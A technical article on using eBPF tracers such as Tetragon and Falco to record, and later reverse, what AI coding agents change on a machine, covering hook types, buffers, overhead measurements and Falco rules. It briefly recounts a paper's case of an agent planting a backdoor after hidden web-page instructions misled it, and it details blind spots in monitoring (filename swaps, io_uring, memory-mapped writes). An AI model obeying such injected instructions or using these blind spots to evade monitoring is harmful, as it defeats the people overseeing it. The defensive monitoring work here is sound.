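# eBPF runtime tracers (Tetragon, Falco, Tracee) as records of what AI agents change

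## How eBPF tracers observe what an agent's commands do

eBPF is a part of the Linux kernel that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel, at points the administrator chooses, without rewriting the kernel or restarting the machine. It grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter, a mechanism for picking packets out of network traffic, and kept the name long after its uses had spread. Security teams now rely on it to watch running systems. Tetragon, Falco and Tracee, three open-source tracers, load eBPF programs that report process launches, file operations and network connections as they happen. AI agents that work through a command line give such tools another possible use: when an agent breaks something, a tracer's record of what it changed might help a person to change it back.

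Coding agents already keep some records of what they do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an open-source agent, OpenDev, that stores the full conversation as JSON and logs file changes for rollback. OpenDev can also run arbitrary shell commands, overwrite files and start processes that keep running after the command returns. When an agent edits a file with its own editing tool, the change is easy to log because the agent's code does the writing. When it runs a shell command, it has the text it sent, the output and an exit code. If the command was `make install` or a Python script the agent had just written, these can leave out most of what the command changed outside the agent, including the files it wrote, the processes it launched and the requests it sent.

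*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tracer built for agents, describes an agent that sets out to refactor some code but plants a backdoor after being misled by instructions hidden in a web page. A monitor inside the agent's software records a successful "execute script" call, while an operating-system monitor records a bash process writing to a file. The paper argues that neither monitor connects the agent's intention with its action. Still, somebody who wants to remove the backdoor should start with the operating-system record, since it can include the file's name.

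### System calls and eBPF programs

Ordinary programs run in user space, where the processor stops them from directly accessing the disk, the network card or one another's memory. To do any of that, a program makes a system call, a request to the kernel, such as `openat` to open a file, `execve` to run another program or `connect` to reach a server. Shells, compilers and scripts all use the same calls, whatever language they are written in, and a tracer can observe those calls without the program's cooperation.

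An eBPF program usually starts as a short piece of C, which a compiler turns into bytecode. A user-space loader passes the bytecode to the kernel, which checks it and translates it into native machine code. The loader then attaches the program to a hook, a chosen point in the kernel. The kernel runs the program each time any process on the machine reaches that point.

The kernel's verifier checks an eBPF program before it runs. A fault in native code running in kernel mode can crash the machine or leak its secrets, and checking for such faults beforehand lets the program run at full speed without slow checks along the way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates the program from the first instruction along every possible path, tracking what kind of value each register holds and within what range. *Verifier*, a page on the developer reference site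 eBPF Docs, gives the example of a register that holds a number between 10 and 30 in a program that branches on whether the number exceeds 20. The verifier splits its state in two, follows one branch with the range 10 to 20, and queues the other with 21 to 30. The kernel refuses to load the program if on any path it could read memory it never wrote, follow a pointer that may be null, step outside the bounds of a data structure or run forever.

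The number of paths to simulate can grow very quickly, so the verifier skips a branch when it has already accepted a more general state at the same instruction, and it rejects the program if it reaches one million explored instructions before finishing. A loop adds to that count on every pass, so one hundred passes over twenty instructions with a few branches among them use up several thousand. Older descriptions give a much lower limit. *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, puts the maximum program length at 4,096 instructions. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, that limit now applies only to programs that unprivileged users load, and tracing programs require root.

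The stack limit affects event records more directly. Every type of eBPF program gets 512 bytes of stack, the working memory for its local variables. A Linux file path can run to 4,096 bytes, as Trail of Bits point out, so a program that gathers a long path into a local variable will not load. Developers get round this with maps, which are arrays, hash tables and similar structures that the kernel keeps between runs of a program and that user-space processes can also read and write. A map with a single large element can serve as scratch space. Maps can also hold settings, so a tracer might store the process IDs of an agent and all its descendants in one and have the eBPF program immediately discard events from other processes, which is called in-kernel filtering.

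An eBPF program is also restricted to the kernel functions that the kernel's developers have made available to its program type. Most tracing programs are not allowed to pause, so if the memory they try to read has been moved to disk, the read fails. An ordinary program would wait for the kernel to fetch it.

### Four kinds of hook

A kprobe can run an eBPF program at the entry of almost any kernel function. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel replaces the instruction at that address with a breakpoint, which interrupts the processor so that the eBPF program can run before the function resumes. A kretprobe does the same when the function returns. The result is available only at the return, when the arguments may no longer be where they were. To record both, a tracer saves the arguments in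 a map at entry and retrieves them at the return. Return probes occasionally fail to fire, which leaves the tracer with a record of the call but not its result. Trail of Bits discusses reports of this, and one suspected cause is a cap on how many return probes can be active at once.

Tracepoints are hooks that kernel developers placed at points they expected people to want to observe, such as the entry and exit of system calls or the moment a process begins running a new program. Each one delivers a fixed set of fields, whose layout an administrator can look up in a file under `/sys/kernel/tracing`, as eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_TRACEPOINT* shows. Until someone attaches a program, the tracepoint is an instruction that does nothing. In the *BPF Design Q&A*, the kernel's developers answer "NO" when asked whether tracepoints are part of the stable interface, and they give the same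 answer for kprobe sites. Houssel and colleagues, however, call tracepoints stable. In practice, developers try to keep tracepoints steady, while an internal function that a kprobe attaches to can disappear in any release when someone cleans up the code.

Newer kernels offer fentry and fexit, which cover much the same functions as kprobes with less overhead. The kernel patches the start of the function to jump to a trampoline, a short piece of generated code that calls the eBPF program directly, without the interrupt a kprobe triggers. An fexit program receives both the arguments and the return value, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_TRACING*, so the tracer no longer needs a map to store the arguments until the function returns.

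LSM hooks are the points where the kernel calls its security modules, such as SELinux and AppArmor, to check whether an operation is allowed. An eBPF program attached to one can block an operation as well as observe it. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) explains that, in the usual form of attachment, the program returns zero to allow the operation or an error code to block it, and also receives the return value of the eBPF program that ran before it. Houssel and colleagues registered their program last in the chain, so that it ran only for operations that every other module had allowed. They count this as capturing the verdict with a single hook, whereas other kinds of hook need one program at entry and another at exit. The verdict covers only permission, so an allowed operation can still fail, as when the kernel approves the creation of a file but the disk is full.

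Hook position also matters because a tracer that hooks system call entry can record one file while the kernel opens another. Many system calls take a pointer to data in the calling program's memory, typically a filename. The hook reads the name from that memory, and the kernel later reads it again for its own use. Between the two reads, another thread of the same program can change the name. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one such pointer, and 96 of those take a pointer to a filename or file handle. LSM hooks resist this attack because they run after the kernel has made its own copy. There is no reason for an agent's routine build commands to change filenames this way, but a malicious package that the agent installs might.

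### One event from start to finish

If an agent runs `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env` in a project directory where `.env` already holds a database password, the agent's log will show the command, no output, and an exit code of zero.

Bash has to open the file before it can send any output there. It calls `openat` with a pointer to the string `.env` and flags that request write-only access, create the file if it does not exist, and truncate it to zero length if it does. The processor switches into the kernel, and the tracepoint at the entry of `openat` fires. The tracer's first eBPF program runs on the same processor core and in the context of the bash process, so the helper functions for the current process ID, user, command name and container group return bash's details. The program copies the flags and the filename into a map under the calling thread's ID. The read fails if the memory holding the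 filename is not loaded. Trail of Bits suggests saving the pointer at entry and reading the string after the kernel has used it, which makes the read more likely to succeed but also gives a hostile program more time to swap the name.

To handle bash's request, the kernel then looks up the file, runs the security modules' checks, opens the file and empties it. This erases the password before bash writes any data.

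When `openat` returns, the exit tracepoint fires and a second eBPF program runs. It has the return value, which is a small number (a file descriptor, by which bash will refer to the open file) on success and a negative error code on failure. It fetches the saved arguments from the map and asks for space in the buffer that leads to user space. If it gets the space, it fills in the record there and submits it. The result is one event, whose content might look like this:

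```
time        8123.304112 s since boot
process     4127 (bash), parent 4098, user 1000
operation   openat ".env", working directory /home/dev/shop
flags       write-only, create, truncate
result      3
```

The tracer's user-space part, called the reader here, is an ordinary process at the other end of the buffer. It maps the buffer into its own memory, so it can fetch records without a system call for each one. eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_RINGBUF* covers the details. Two counters mark how far the eBPF programs have written and how far the reader has read. Each record begins with an eight-byte header, in which one bit means that a program is still filling the record in. The reader waits for that bit to clear, takes the record, and moves its counter forward. When it has caught up, it sleeps until the kernel wakes it when a program submits another record.

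Meanwhile, Bash makes the new file its standard output and calls `write` with descriptor 1 and eight bytes of text. The call doesn't include a filename, so to connect the write with `.env`, the tracer must either have tracked the descriptor since the file was opened or look up the descriptor's file inside the kernel.

### Buffers and the order of events

Tracers have two main ways of moving events out of the kernel. The older is the perf buffer, a set of buffers with one for each CPU. An eBPF program writes to the buffer of the CPU it is running on, and the reader collects events from all of them. In *BPF ring buffer*, Nakryiko (2020) describes writing a tool that tracked when processes were created, launched a new program and exited. Short-lived processes can do all three within milliseconds while the scheduler moves them between CPUs, and his events often arrived out of order. The code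 to reorder them was far more complicated than the task seemed to warrant.

The order of events matters more for reversing changes than for collecting statistics. Suppose an agent renames `config.yml` to `config.bak` and then writes a new `config.yml`. Undoing this means deleting the new file and then renaming the backup. If the two events arrive in the wrong order, a script that works backwards through them will first rename the backup over the new file and then delete the result, losing both versions. A timestamp or counter in each event lets the program reading them sort them afterwards, as long as it waits long enough for late events.

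The BPF ring buffer, the newer design, is one buffer that all CPUs share. A program first reserves space and later commits the finished record, and a lock lets only one program reserve at a time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, the reader gets records in the order they were reserved, and gets each one only after the programs have finished all the earlier ones, so a slow program can briefly hold back the records behind it. The order of reservation is close to the order of the operations but can differ from it. If two processes on different CPUs change the same directory at nearly the same moment, the one whose change took effect first may reach its exit hook second. This can happen with parallel builds or several agents in one directory, but it hardly arises when an agent runs commands one after another.

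A shared buffer also uses memory better. With separate buffers, a burst of activity on one CPU can overflow that CPU's buffer while the others are nearly empty. A program also writes directly into the space it has reserved, so a large record never has to fit on the 512-byte stack. The record in Nakryiko's example would be too large for the stack, because a process ID, a 16-byte command name and room for 512 bytes of path take up 532 bytes.

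### Why the traced program does not wait

The eBPF program runs synchronously, so bash waits while the few hundred instructions at the hook execute. That wait is the overhead of tracing. Delivery to the reader is asynchronous, so bash continues once the eBPF program has submitted its record or failed to, whether or not the reader ever picks it up.

When the buffer is full, the eBPF program's request for space fails immediately. The program can only return, so the event is lost even though the operation still takes place. Nakryiko's example uses a 256-kilobyte buffer. Each record takes up 544 bytes with its header and padding, so if the reader stalls, the buffer can hold 481 records before events are lost. A large build can start that many processes in moments. Making processes wait for space could leave the reader stuck, because the hooks run in the path of every process on the machine, including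 the reader. If the reader opened a file to save its log while the buffer was full, it would wait for space that only it could free.

By default, a full ring buffer drops new events. Xu (2025), in *Add overwrite mode for BPF ring buffer*, proposed an optional mode that discards the oldest events instead, arguing that recent events are more useful for diagnosing a fault. The change is now in the mainline Linux kernel. Someone undoing a whole session needs the early events as much as the recent ones, since the overwritten password file may be at either end. The usual library for reading perf buffers calls a function in the reader when samples are lost, so the reader can at least detect the gap. Nakryiko left this notification out of the ring buffer to limit the overhead of its shared lock, so the tracer's developers have to count failed reservations in their own eBPF code.

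Asynchronous delivery also means that the reader receives events late, even when none are lost. By the time it receives the event for bash opening `.env`, the file is already empty and bash may have exited, which removes its entry from the process table. The eBPF program therefore has to collect each event's context (process, parent, user, path, flags, container) at the hook, unless the tracer has already stored it from earlier events. If the reader responds by backing up `.env`, it will copy either an empty file or the new contents.

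### What a record needs if someone is to reverse it

Security analysts try to build a history, called provenance, from such events. Houssel and colleagues describe it as a record of how programs allocated, modified and used the kernel's objects, and of the subject responsible. Analysts read this history to explain an incident. Someone who wants to undo the incident has to act on each entry, and needs six things to do so.

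1. Which object changed. `.env` identifies nothing without the directory in which bash was working, and inside a container the same full path leads to a different file than it does on the host. Files also change names, so a device and inode number (the filesystem's own identifier for a file) is a useful supplement to the path. For a connection, the object is the remote address and port, and ideally the resource on the server that the request touched.

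2. How it changed: creation, truncation, a write of so many bytes at a given position, a rename with both names, a deletion, a change of permissions.

3. In what order the changes took effect, because reversal runs through them backwards.

4. By whom. A process ID and a user are a beginning, but the agent and its owner often share a user account. What separates the agent's work from the owner's is process lineage, the chain of parent and child processes that leads from the command back to the agent.

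5. Whether the operation succeeded. A refused deletion needs no undoing, and an attempt to undo it may do damage of its own. Success can also be partial: `write` returns the number of bytes it accepted, which may be fewer than the program offered.

6. The prior state, meaning the content and attributes that the file had before the operation. Sometimes this is simply that the file did not exist, and even that takes care to establish. An `openat` call with the creation flag normally succeeds in the same way whether it made a new file or opened an old one. In the first case the remedy is to delete `.env`, and in the second to put the password back.

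The last requirement is hard to meet for a request that has left the machine, because the state it changed is on someone else's server. Reversing the change means sending that server a second request, which requires knowing what the agent asked for in the first.

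## A 2026 experiment comparing kprobes, tracepoints and LSM hooks

The hook partly determines which of these six facts an event can contain. A system call has no result yet at entry, and at an LSM hook the kernel has usually identified the file but not finished the operation. In August 2026, Houssel and colleagues published measurements of the overhead each kind of hook adds, and of the additional overhead of recording the verdict as well as the attempt.

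The experiment ran on a 24-core host with Linux 6.1 and used three workloads of 50,000 operations each, one each for network, file and process activity. Its eBPF programs attached at two locations, the system call itself and the security check that the kernel makes while handling the call. The kernel routes each such check through a function whose name begins with `security_`, which calls the installed security modules in turn. A kprobe or an fentry program can attach to this function as it would to any other, while an LSM program runs as one of the modules it calls.

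Overheads at the security check were:

| eBPF program | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| kprobe, entry only | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| kprobe and kretprobe, with verdict | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
| fentry and fexit, with verdict | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| LSM program, with verdict | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

When the verdict wasn't recorded, fentry programs had the lowest overhead per hook. They added 1.04% on the process workload, though Houssel and colleagues call their lead over LSM programs negligible given the variance. The kernel reaches both kinds through a trampoline, but it must also go through the security framework to reach an LSM program. Recording the verdict reversed the order. It nearly doubled the overhead of kprobes and fentry programs on the process workload, and on the file workload the kprobe pair had 1.8 times the overhead of the LSM program.

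Programs attached to system calls, which include all the tracepoint programs in this comparison, added more overhead than programs attached to the security check, even when they recorded only the entry to the call. The difference was largest for file operations.

The file workload was the most expensive wherever the hook was. Houssel and colleagues attribute this to the longer arguments that the eBPF program has to parse and to slow work in the kernel itself, such as computing a security label for each new file. A coding agent can produce a similar load, since installing the packages for a large JavaScript project can create tens of thousands of files with one command. But agents also spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply, so the overhead over a whole session should be well below these figures. At that level, cost is a weaker reason to prefer one hook over another than what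 each hook can record. (The study tested filtering and event loss separately.)

### Why the verdict takes two hooks or one

Suppose an agent runs a cleanup script that tries to delete 300 files, and 12 of them are in a directory that the agent's user account cannot write to. The kernel refuses those 12 deletions. A tracer that hooks only the entry of the `unlink` system call still reports 300 deletions. Anyone who then restores all 300 files from last night's backup will overwrite 12 intact files with older versions.

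Houssel and colleagues argue that a provenance record must leave out refused writes and deletions, which are not side effects. They add that refused attempts are still useful for other purposes, because they show what an attacker tried to do.

A kprobe on a `security_` function runs before any security module has returned a decision, so the tracer also needs a kretprobe on that function to record the decision, just as it needs both entry and exit hooks on a system call. Houssel and colleagues also count fentry and fexit as two attachments.

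An LSM program registered last gets both the arguments and the verdict from a single hook. The `security_` function calls the modules in order and stops at the first refusal, so the program runs only if every earlier module allowed the operation. It also doesn't depend on a return probe, which might fail to fire.

Although LSM hooks come last, some still run before the kernel checks ordinary file permissions. When a program deletes a file, the kernel calls `security_path_unlink` before it checks whether the user may write to the directory, and `security_inode_unlink` after. A tracer using `security_path_unlink` would still report the 12 refused deletions in the example, so a developer who wants a record of real changes has to choose among the LSM hooks carefully.

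### Counting file creations

The file workload created 50,000 files and reopened each one for reading, for a total of 100,000 opens. Programs attached to the system call had to check each open for the flag that requests creation. One program ran at entry and another at exit, so finding the 50,000 creations took 200,000 runs. The LSM hook `inode_init_security`, which the kernel calls while setting up a new file, fired 50,000 times.

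This hook is more useful for undoing changes than the benchmark shows. In the benchmark, every open with the creation flag made a new file, so checking for the flag was enough to detect creations. In an ordinary project, many opens with the flag don't create a file. Bash set the flag when it overwrote the existing `.env`, so a tracer that relied on the flag would report a creation, and a script that reversed creations would delete the file.

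`inode_init_security` does not fire for an existing file, so an event from it also shows that the file did not exist before. But a tracer that used only this hook would have no event for `.env`, and so no record of the lost password. It would also need a hook on truncation.

### Allowed operations that fail or stop short

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes LSM hooks as decision points that run before a sensitive operation completes. The lower-overhead LSM event in Houssel and colleagues' comparison therefore lacks the return value that a system call's exit hook provides.

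The example output in *Filename access*, a page of Tetragon's documentation, shows the difference. Someone edits `/etc/passwd` with `vi`, and Tetragon reports an event from `security_file_permission`. The event includes the path, the number 2 for a write, and a return value of 0, which means the kernel allowed the operation. It does not include the number of bytes written or their position in the file, because the kernel had not written anything yet.

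*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach in a tracer that follows agents' files and processes. Its return-side hooks record a write only if the kernel reports that it transferred at least one byte, and a rename only if it returned zero. This excludes both failed and refused operations from the record. It also requires a program to run after the operation, by which time the single LSM program has already finished.

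This matters less for reversal if there is a copy of the file from just before the operation. Comparing the file with that copy exposes a false report of a write, because the two are identical, but a write that the tracer missed leaves damage that nobody knows to repair. So if a developer can use only one hook for each operation, it is better to record everything the kernel allowed and check later which operations took effect. Without such a copy, it is better to add a second hook that records the return value.

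### Gaps in the LSM hooks

Linux 6.14 has 407 system calls and, by Houssel and colleagues' count, 265 LSM hooks, and the two do not map one to one. Programs can write to a file with `write`, `sendfile`, `copy_file_range` or several asynchronous interfaces. All of these pass through `security_file_permission`, so Tetragon's developers suggest hooking that function instead of each call. Conversely, the single `openat` call that emptied `.env` passes one check for opening the file and another for truncating it.

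Truncation can erase a file's entire contents without a write, so `security_file_permission` does not report it. Tetragon's example policy adds a separate hook for truncation.

Some movements of data reach no LSM hook. Houssel and colleagues cite work by Laurent Georget and colleagues, who used control-flow graphs of the kernel to check which system calls reach a hook on every path. In Linux 4.3, they found hooks missing for pipes, `splice` (which moves data between two open files or pipes inside the kernel), repeated messages on a socket, and the release of mapped and shared memory. Kernel developers have since added some of these hooks. CamFlow, a research system that tries to record every flow of information, needs a kernel patch that adds hooks, and the standard kernel has adopted only part of it.

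These gaps matter more to an analyst tracing where data came from than to someone undoing an agent's changes. If an agent's command downloads an archive and pipes it into a program that unpacks it, the record doesn't connect the download to the unpacked files because the pipe event is missing. The program still creates those files in the ordinary way, so an LSM hook can report each one, but the person undoing the changes has less evidence of which ones belong together.

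### Writes through memory mappings

System-call hooks also have gaps. The arguments they read at entry may differ from those the kernel finally uses, and some ordinary programs change files without making a system call for each change.

One way to change a file without calling `write` is to map it into memory. A program calls `mmap` to make the file appear as a region of its own memory, then reads and changes it with the same processor instructions it uses for any variable. The kernel copies the changed pages to disk later. An agent might write a Python script that opens a large array with NumPy's `memmap` in read-write mode and sets every negative value to zero. A tracer that hooks system calls would record that the script opened and mapped the file, but it would have no `write` event, however many values the script changed.

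LSM hooks do not capture the individual changes either. Tetragon recommends hooking `security_mmap_file`, which fires when the program creates the mapping, because the accesses that follow are hard to catch. The hook also fires often for harmless reasons, since nearly every program maps its shared libraries when it starts. Most of these mappings are private, and according to the Linux manual's *mmap(2)*, changes to a private mapping do not reach the underlying file. The tracer can therefore discard private mappings and keep those that are both shared and writable.

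Compiling a program can create such a mapping. LLD, the linker from the LLVM compiler project, writes the finished program through a mapped output file by default. The Rust team's *Rust 1.90.0* (2025) made LLD the default linker for Rust on 64-bit x86 Linux, so an agent that runs `cargo build` there will usually write the compiled program this way. LLD writes the file under a temporary name and then renames it, so hooks on file creation and renaming still record that the program appeared. That record is enough to find and remove the program, and anyone with the source code can rebuild the previous version. The NumPy script is worse because it changes an existing file in place, and the old values may not be stored anywhere else.

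Hooking the point where the kernel writes the changed pages to disk doesn't help much either. The kernel decides when to write them, often after the program has gone on to other work, and one write can combine many changes or repeat part of an earlier one. The developer terrelln (2019), in *[LLD][ELF] Support --[no-]mmap-output-file with F_no_mmap*, describes an extreme case. While LLD linked a 9-gigabyte program on a compressed filesystem, memory ran short and the kernel kept flushing the same blocks. Linking took 894 seconds with the output file mapped into memory and 126 seconds without the mapping.

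terrelln's patch gave LLD a working option to turn the mapping off, which also turns the output into ordinary writes that a tracer can record. Anyone who relies on it should check the version. According to LLVM's *lld 24.0.0git Release Notes*, the options for turning the mapping on and off were the wrong way round in LLVM 21 and 22.

The end of a mapping is also hard to identify. A program can close the file immediately after mapping it and continue to change it through memory, so a tracer can't treat the close as the end of the changes. The mapping lasts until the program removes it or exits. Removal is one of the operations for which Georget and colleagues found no LSM hook, but a hook on the `munmap` system call can record it, and a process-exit event covers mappings that the program never removes. Between the start and end of the mapping, a tracer can report only that the process may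 have changed any part of the mapped region. Reversing those changes requires a copy of the region from before the mapping.

### File operations through io_uring

Programs that do a lot of input and output, such as databases, can use io_uring to avoid making a separate system call for each operation. According to the Linux manual page *io_uring(7)*, the program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program describes each operation, such as "write these 4,096 bytes to this file", in an entry on the submission queue, and the kernel places the result on the completion queue.

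The program then calls `io_uring_enter` to tell the kernel there are entries to process, and one call can cover many of them. A tracer that hooks `openat` and `write` gets no events when a program opens, writes and closes files through io_uring. If the tracer also hooks `io_uring_enter`, the call's arguments show how many entries the program submitted but not which files they concern. In polling mode, a kernel thread watches the submission queue, so the program doesn't need to call `io_uring_enter` at all.

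LSM hooks do much better with io_uring. In May 2021, kernel developers on the linux-audit mailing list debated whether io_uring needed special support in Linux's audit system, which keeps a security log of system calls. Stefan Metzmacher pointed out that opening a file through io_uring uses the same internal function as an ordinary open, and so reaches `security_file_open`. He had also found that the socket operations for connecting, sending and receiving go through their usual security checks. Richard Guy Briggs replied that the audit system still needed its own hooks, because io_uring bypasses the system call where audit normally collects its context. Tetragon also lists io_uring among the interfaces that reach `security_file_permission`.

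The kernel's developers sided with Briggs. A patch by Moore (2021), *audit, io_uring, io-wq*, added separate audit records for io_uring operations and was included in Linux 5.16 (Phoronix, *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16*). An eBPF tracer that hooks only system calls still misses these operations, because the audit system is a different mechanism. Cui and colleagues ran their tracer on the much newer Linux 6.8 and still list io_uring operations and memory-mapped files among the things it cannot observe.

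Even with LSM hooks, an io_uring event may show the name of a worker thread, such as `iou-wrk-4127`, instead of the command that made the request. This happens when the kernel hands the operation to a worker and the eBPF program reads the current command name. On current kernels the worker belongs to the process that made the request, so the process ID can still be used to trace the event to the agent.

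The order can also be uncertain because, according to the Linux manual, the kernel may carry out requests in any order when several are in progress. Two overlapping writes to one file could therefore reach the LSM hook in one order and take effect in the other. This should seldom mislead someone working backwards through the record, because a program that depends on the order has to link the requests or wait for each result.

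## Falco: a stream of system calls matched against rules

The security company Sysdig started Falco. The project joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in 2018 and reached its "graduated" level in 2024, according to CNCF's *Falco links real time detection with forensic level analysis* (2025). CNCF hosts open-source projects for running servers. Falco collects its events at the system call, which leaves gaps in its record. A program can change a file through a memory mapping or io_uring without making a `write` call for Falco to report.

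Falco is designed to send an alert when a system call matches a rule describing suspicious behaviour. An administrator writes these rules. Falco needs some reconfiguration to produce a list of everything an agent changed.

### From the kernel driver to the rules

Falco calls its kernel-side part a driver and offers two, the modern eBPF probe and a kernel module. The module is native code that the verifier does not check, and it supports kernels too old for the modern probe. An earlier eBPF probe needed a separate build for each kernel version, and Falco announced its removal in the release notes for version 0.44, from May 2026. The modern probe relies on CO-RE, which uses the kernel's own type information to adapt one compiled program to different kernels.

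The driver attaches to two tracepoints that fire at the entry and exit of every system call on the machine. Each time one fires, the driver first checks whether Falco is set to monitor that call, and returns immediately if not. In Falco's published metrics sample from a 96-CPU server, each run averaged about 0.2 microseconds.

Falco used to send one event at the entry of each system call and another at the exit. Since version 0.42, it sends only the exit event for most calls. According to its release notes, version 0.43 restores the path a program passed to `execve`, which this change had accidentally removed. That path may be a symbolic link to the program that actually runs. The exit event is more useful for a record of changes because it includes the return value.

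Falco's *Kernel Events* describes an event header that holds the time, the thread ID, the event's length and type, and the number of parameters. For `dup3`, which copies a file descriptor, the parameters are the result, the old descriptor, the new descriptor and the flags. Such an event does not include the names of the program, its parent or the file.

Two user-space libraries prepare the driver's events for Falco's rule engine. libscap reads the events, can save them to capture files, and gathers information about the state of the operating system (Douglas, 2025). libsinsp then adds process, user and file information to each event and evaluates filters.

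### Which system calls Falco collects

By default, Falco collects the system calls that the loaded rules mention, plus those it needs to track processes and open files. *Adaptive Syscalls Selection in Falco* (Kilby, Scolaro and Di Pierro, 2023) lists these calls for version 0.35. The rules mentioned 32 calls, including those that open, rename and delete files, launch programs and connect to servers. Falco added another 40 for tracking, such as `clone`, `close` and `chdir`. The 72 calls do not include `write`, `chmod` or `truncate`.

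If an agent ran `chmod -R 777 .` with this list, Falco would record the launch of `chmod` but not the permissions it changed. If a Python script emptied a log with `os.truncate("app.log", 0)`, Falco would record no event for the truncation. The list does include `io_uring_setup`, so the record at least shows that a process prepared to use io_uring and that some of its file operations may be missing. The list varies with the version and the rules. Starting Falco with `--dry-run` and debug logging prints the current one.

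Three settings under `base_syscalls` in the configuration file change the selection:

- `all` collects every call that Falco supports, including `write`, at a cost in performance.
- `custom_set` replaces the bookkeeping calls with the administrator's own list, and a poor choice can disrupt Falco's tracking.
- `repair` makes Falco work out the fewest bookkeeping calls that the loaded rules need. For a test rule about program launches, it chose 16.

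An administrator can collect `chmod` by naming it in a rule. This does not work for `write`, because Falco leaves out the busiest calls, with a warning, unless the `all` setting is on. According to Terzolo and Jiménez Miras in *Modern eBPF probe is ready to shine*, Falco extracts the full arguments of some calls but reports only that others happened. An administrator who adds a call should therefore check that its events name the file before relying on it.

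### How descriptor 7 gets its path

libsinsp keeps a table of processes and, for each process, a table of its open descriptors. Falco updates both from the stream of events. A `clone` event adds a child process with a copy of its parent's descriptors, and `execve` replaces the program name and command line. `openat` adds a descriptor, `dup2` copies one to another number, and `close` removes it. `chdir` changes the directory from which relative paths start.

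Suppose an agent starts a Python script in `/home/dev/shop`, and the script opens `data/scores.csv` and receives file descriptor 7. Falco joins the filename to the working directory and stores the full path under that process's descriptor 7. When the script later calls `write`, the raw event identifies the file only by the number 7. Falco uses the thread ID to find the process, looks up the descriptor and attaches the path to the event.

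If Falco misses the `openat` event that returned descriptor 7, its table has no entry linking that descriptor to a path. If the script then writes to the file a thousand times, all thousand write events can lack a path.

Losing a `dup2` event can be worse, because it produces a wrong path. To run `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env`, bash opens the file as descriptor 3, copies that to descriptor 1 with `dup2`, and writes to descriptor 1. If Falco misses the `dup2` event, its table still lists descriptor 1 as the pipe through which the agent collects output. Falco then attributes the write to the pipe and doesn't flag the error.

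If Falco misses a `clone` event, it may have no record of the new process's parent. Falco detects the process from its next event, but a rule that looks for the agent among the process's ancestors fails to match. Every process that the new one starts has the same gap in its lineage.

When Falco finds that an entry in its tables is missing or out of date, it tries to repair it by reading the details from `/proc`, the directory where Linux lists information about running processes. Version 0.44 added a faster method, which uses eBPF programs called iterators to read the kernel's own lists of processes and open files.

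Both methods need the process to still be running, but an agent's commands often finish very quickly. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, used Sysdig and Falco to record Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. In one session, an agent took ten seconds to complete five rounds of calling its model and running a command. Each command ran in a new bash shell that exited afterwards. The developer saw a single response, but producing it involved 64 `execve` events.

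A different error can occur with a long-lived process, such as a development server that the agent starts in the background. If the shell that launched the server exits, the kernel gives the server a new parent. A lookup after that finds the new parent, and the chain of parent processes no longer leads to the agent.

### A rule for files that an agent opens

The following rule reports files in one project that any descendant of an agent's process opens for writing. It assumes the agent's process is named `claude`.

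```yaml
- rule: Agent opened file for writing
  desc: A descendant of the agent opened a project file for writing
  condition: >
    evt.type in (openat, openat2, open)
    and proc.aname=claude
    and fd.name startswith /home/dev/shop/
    and fd.num>=0 and evt.is_open_write=true
  output: >
    Agent opened file for writing | file=%fd.name
    flags=%evt.arg.flags command=%proc.cmdline pid=%proc.pid
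    parent=%proc.pname grandparent=%proc.aname[2]
  priority: NOTICE
```

For the command that overwrote `.env`, the alert might look like this:

```
09:14:07.304112806: Notice Agent opened file for writing |
file=/home/dev/shop/.env flags=O_TRUNC|O_CREAT|O_WRONLY
command=bash -c echo "DEBUG=1" > .env pid=4127
parent=claude grandparent=bash
```

`fd.name` gives the file's full path, and `evt.arg.flags` includes `O_TRUNC`, the request to truncate it. `proc.cmdline` gives the command line of the process that opened it. The test on `fd.num` excludes failed opens, as does the equivalent condition in an older copy of Falco's rules that OpenStack publishes.

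The test on `proc.aname` links the event to the agent. According to Falco's *Supported Fields*, `proc.aname` without an index matches any ancestor, while `proc.aname[1]` is the parent and `proc.aname[2]` the grandparent. The rule therefore still matches if bash runs `make`, which runs a Python script, which opens the file.

Process names are a weak way to identify an agent, however. Hernández and Lo Prete had to work out the installation paths and process chains for each agent separately. They found that Claude Code ran as a Bun executable (Bun runs JavaScript), Gemini CLI as a script under the system's Node.js, and Codex CLI as its own program. A rule that looked for the ancestor `node` would catch Gemini CLI along with every other Node.js program on the machine.

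### Opened for writing, and written

The alert for `.env` reports that bash opened the file, and the flags show that this truncated it. The alert doesn't show whether bash then wrote anything. Some programs open files with write access and never use it. For example, if an agent runs a `SELECT` query with the `sqlite3` command, SQLite normally opens the database for both reading and writing, so the rule reports it even though the data doesn't change.

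Falco's alerts can overstate what happened. One of Falco's *Default Rules* reports that a shell configuration file "has been modified", even though its condition requires only that a program opened the file for writing. Another reports a file "created below /dev" whenever a program opens a file there with the creation flag, even if the file already existed.

Someone undoing a session can use these alerts as a list of files to compare with a backup. With `all` on, a rule can also report each `write` and show which files received data, but the volume of events rises sharply and the alerts still don't include the files' old contents.

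### Alerts and complete logs

Falco discards an event that matches no rule. With only the rule above, an agent could delete the whole project without producing an alert, because deleting a file uses `unlink`, which that rule doesn't match. A usable record needs further rules for deletions, renames, links, new directories, program launches and connections. Each rule must include the fields a person would need later, because Falco does not keep the rest of the event. Broad rules also add processing time, and a single thread processes Falco's main stream of events. If that thread falls behind, the kernel's buffers fill up.

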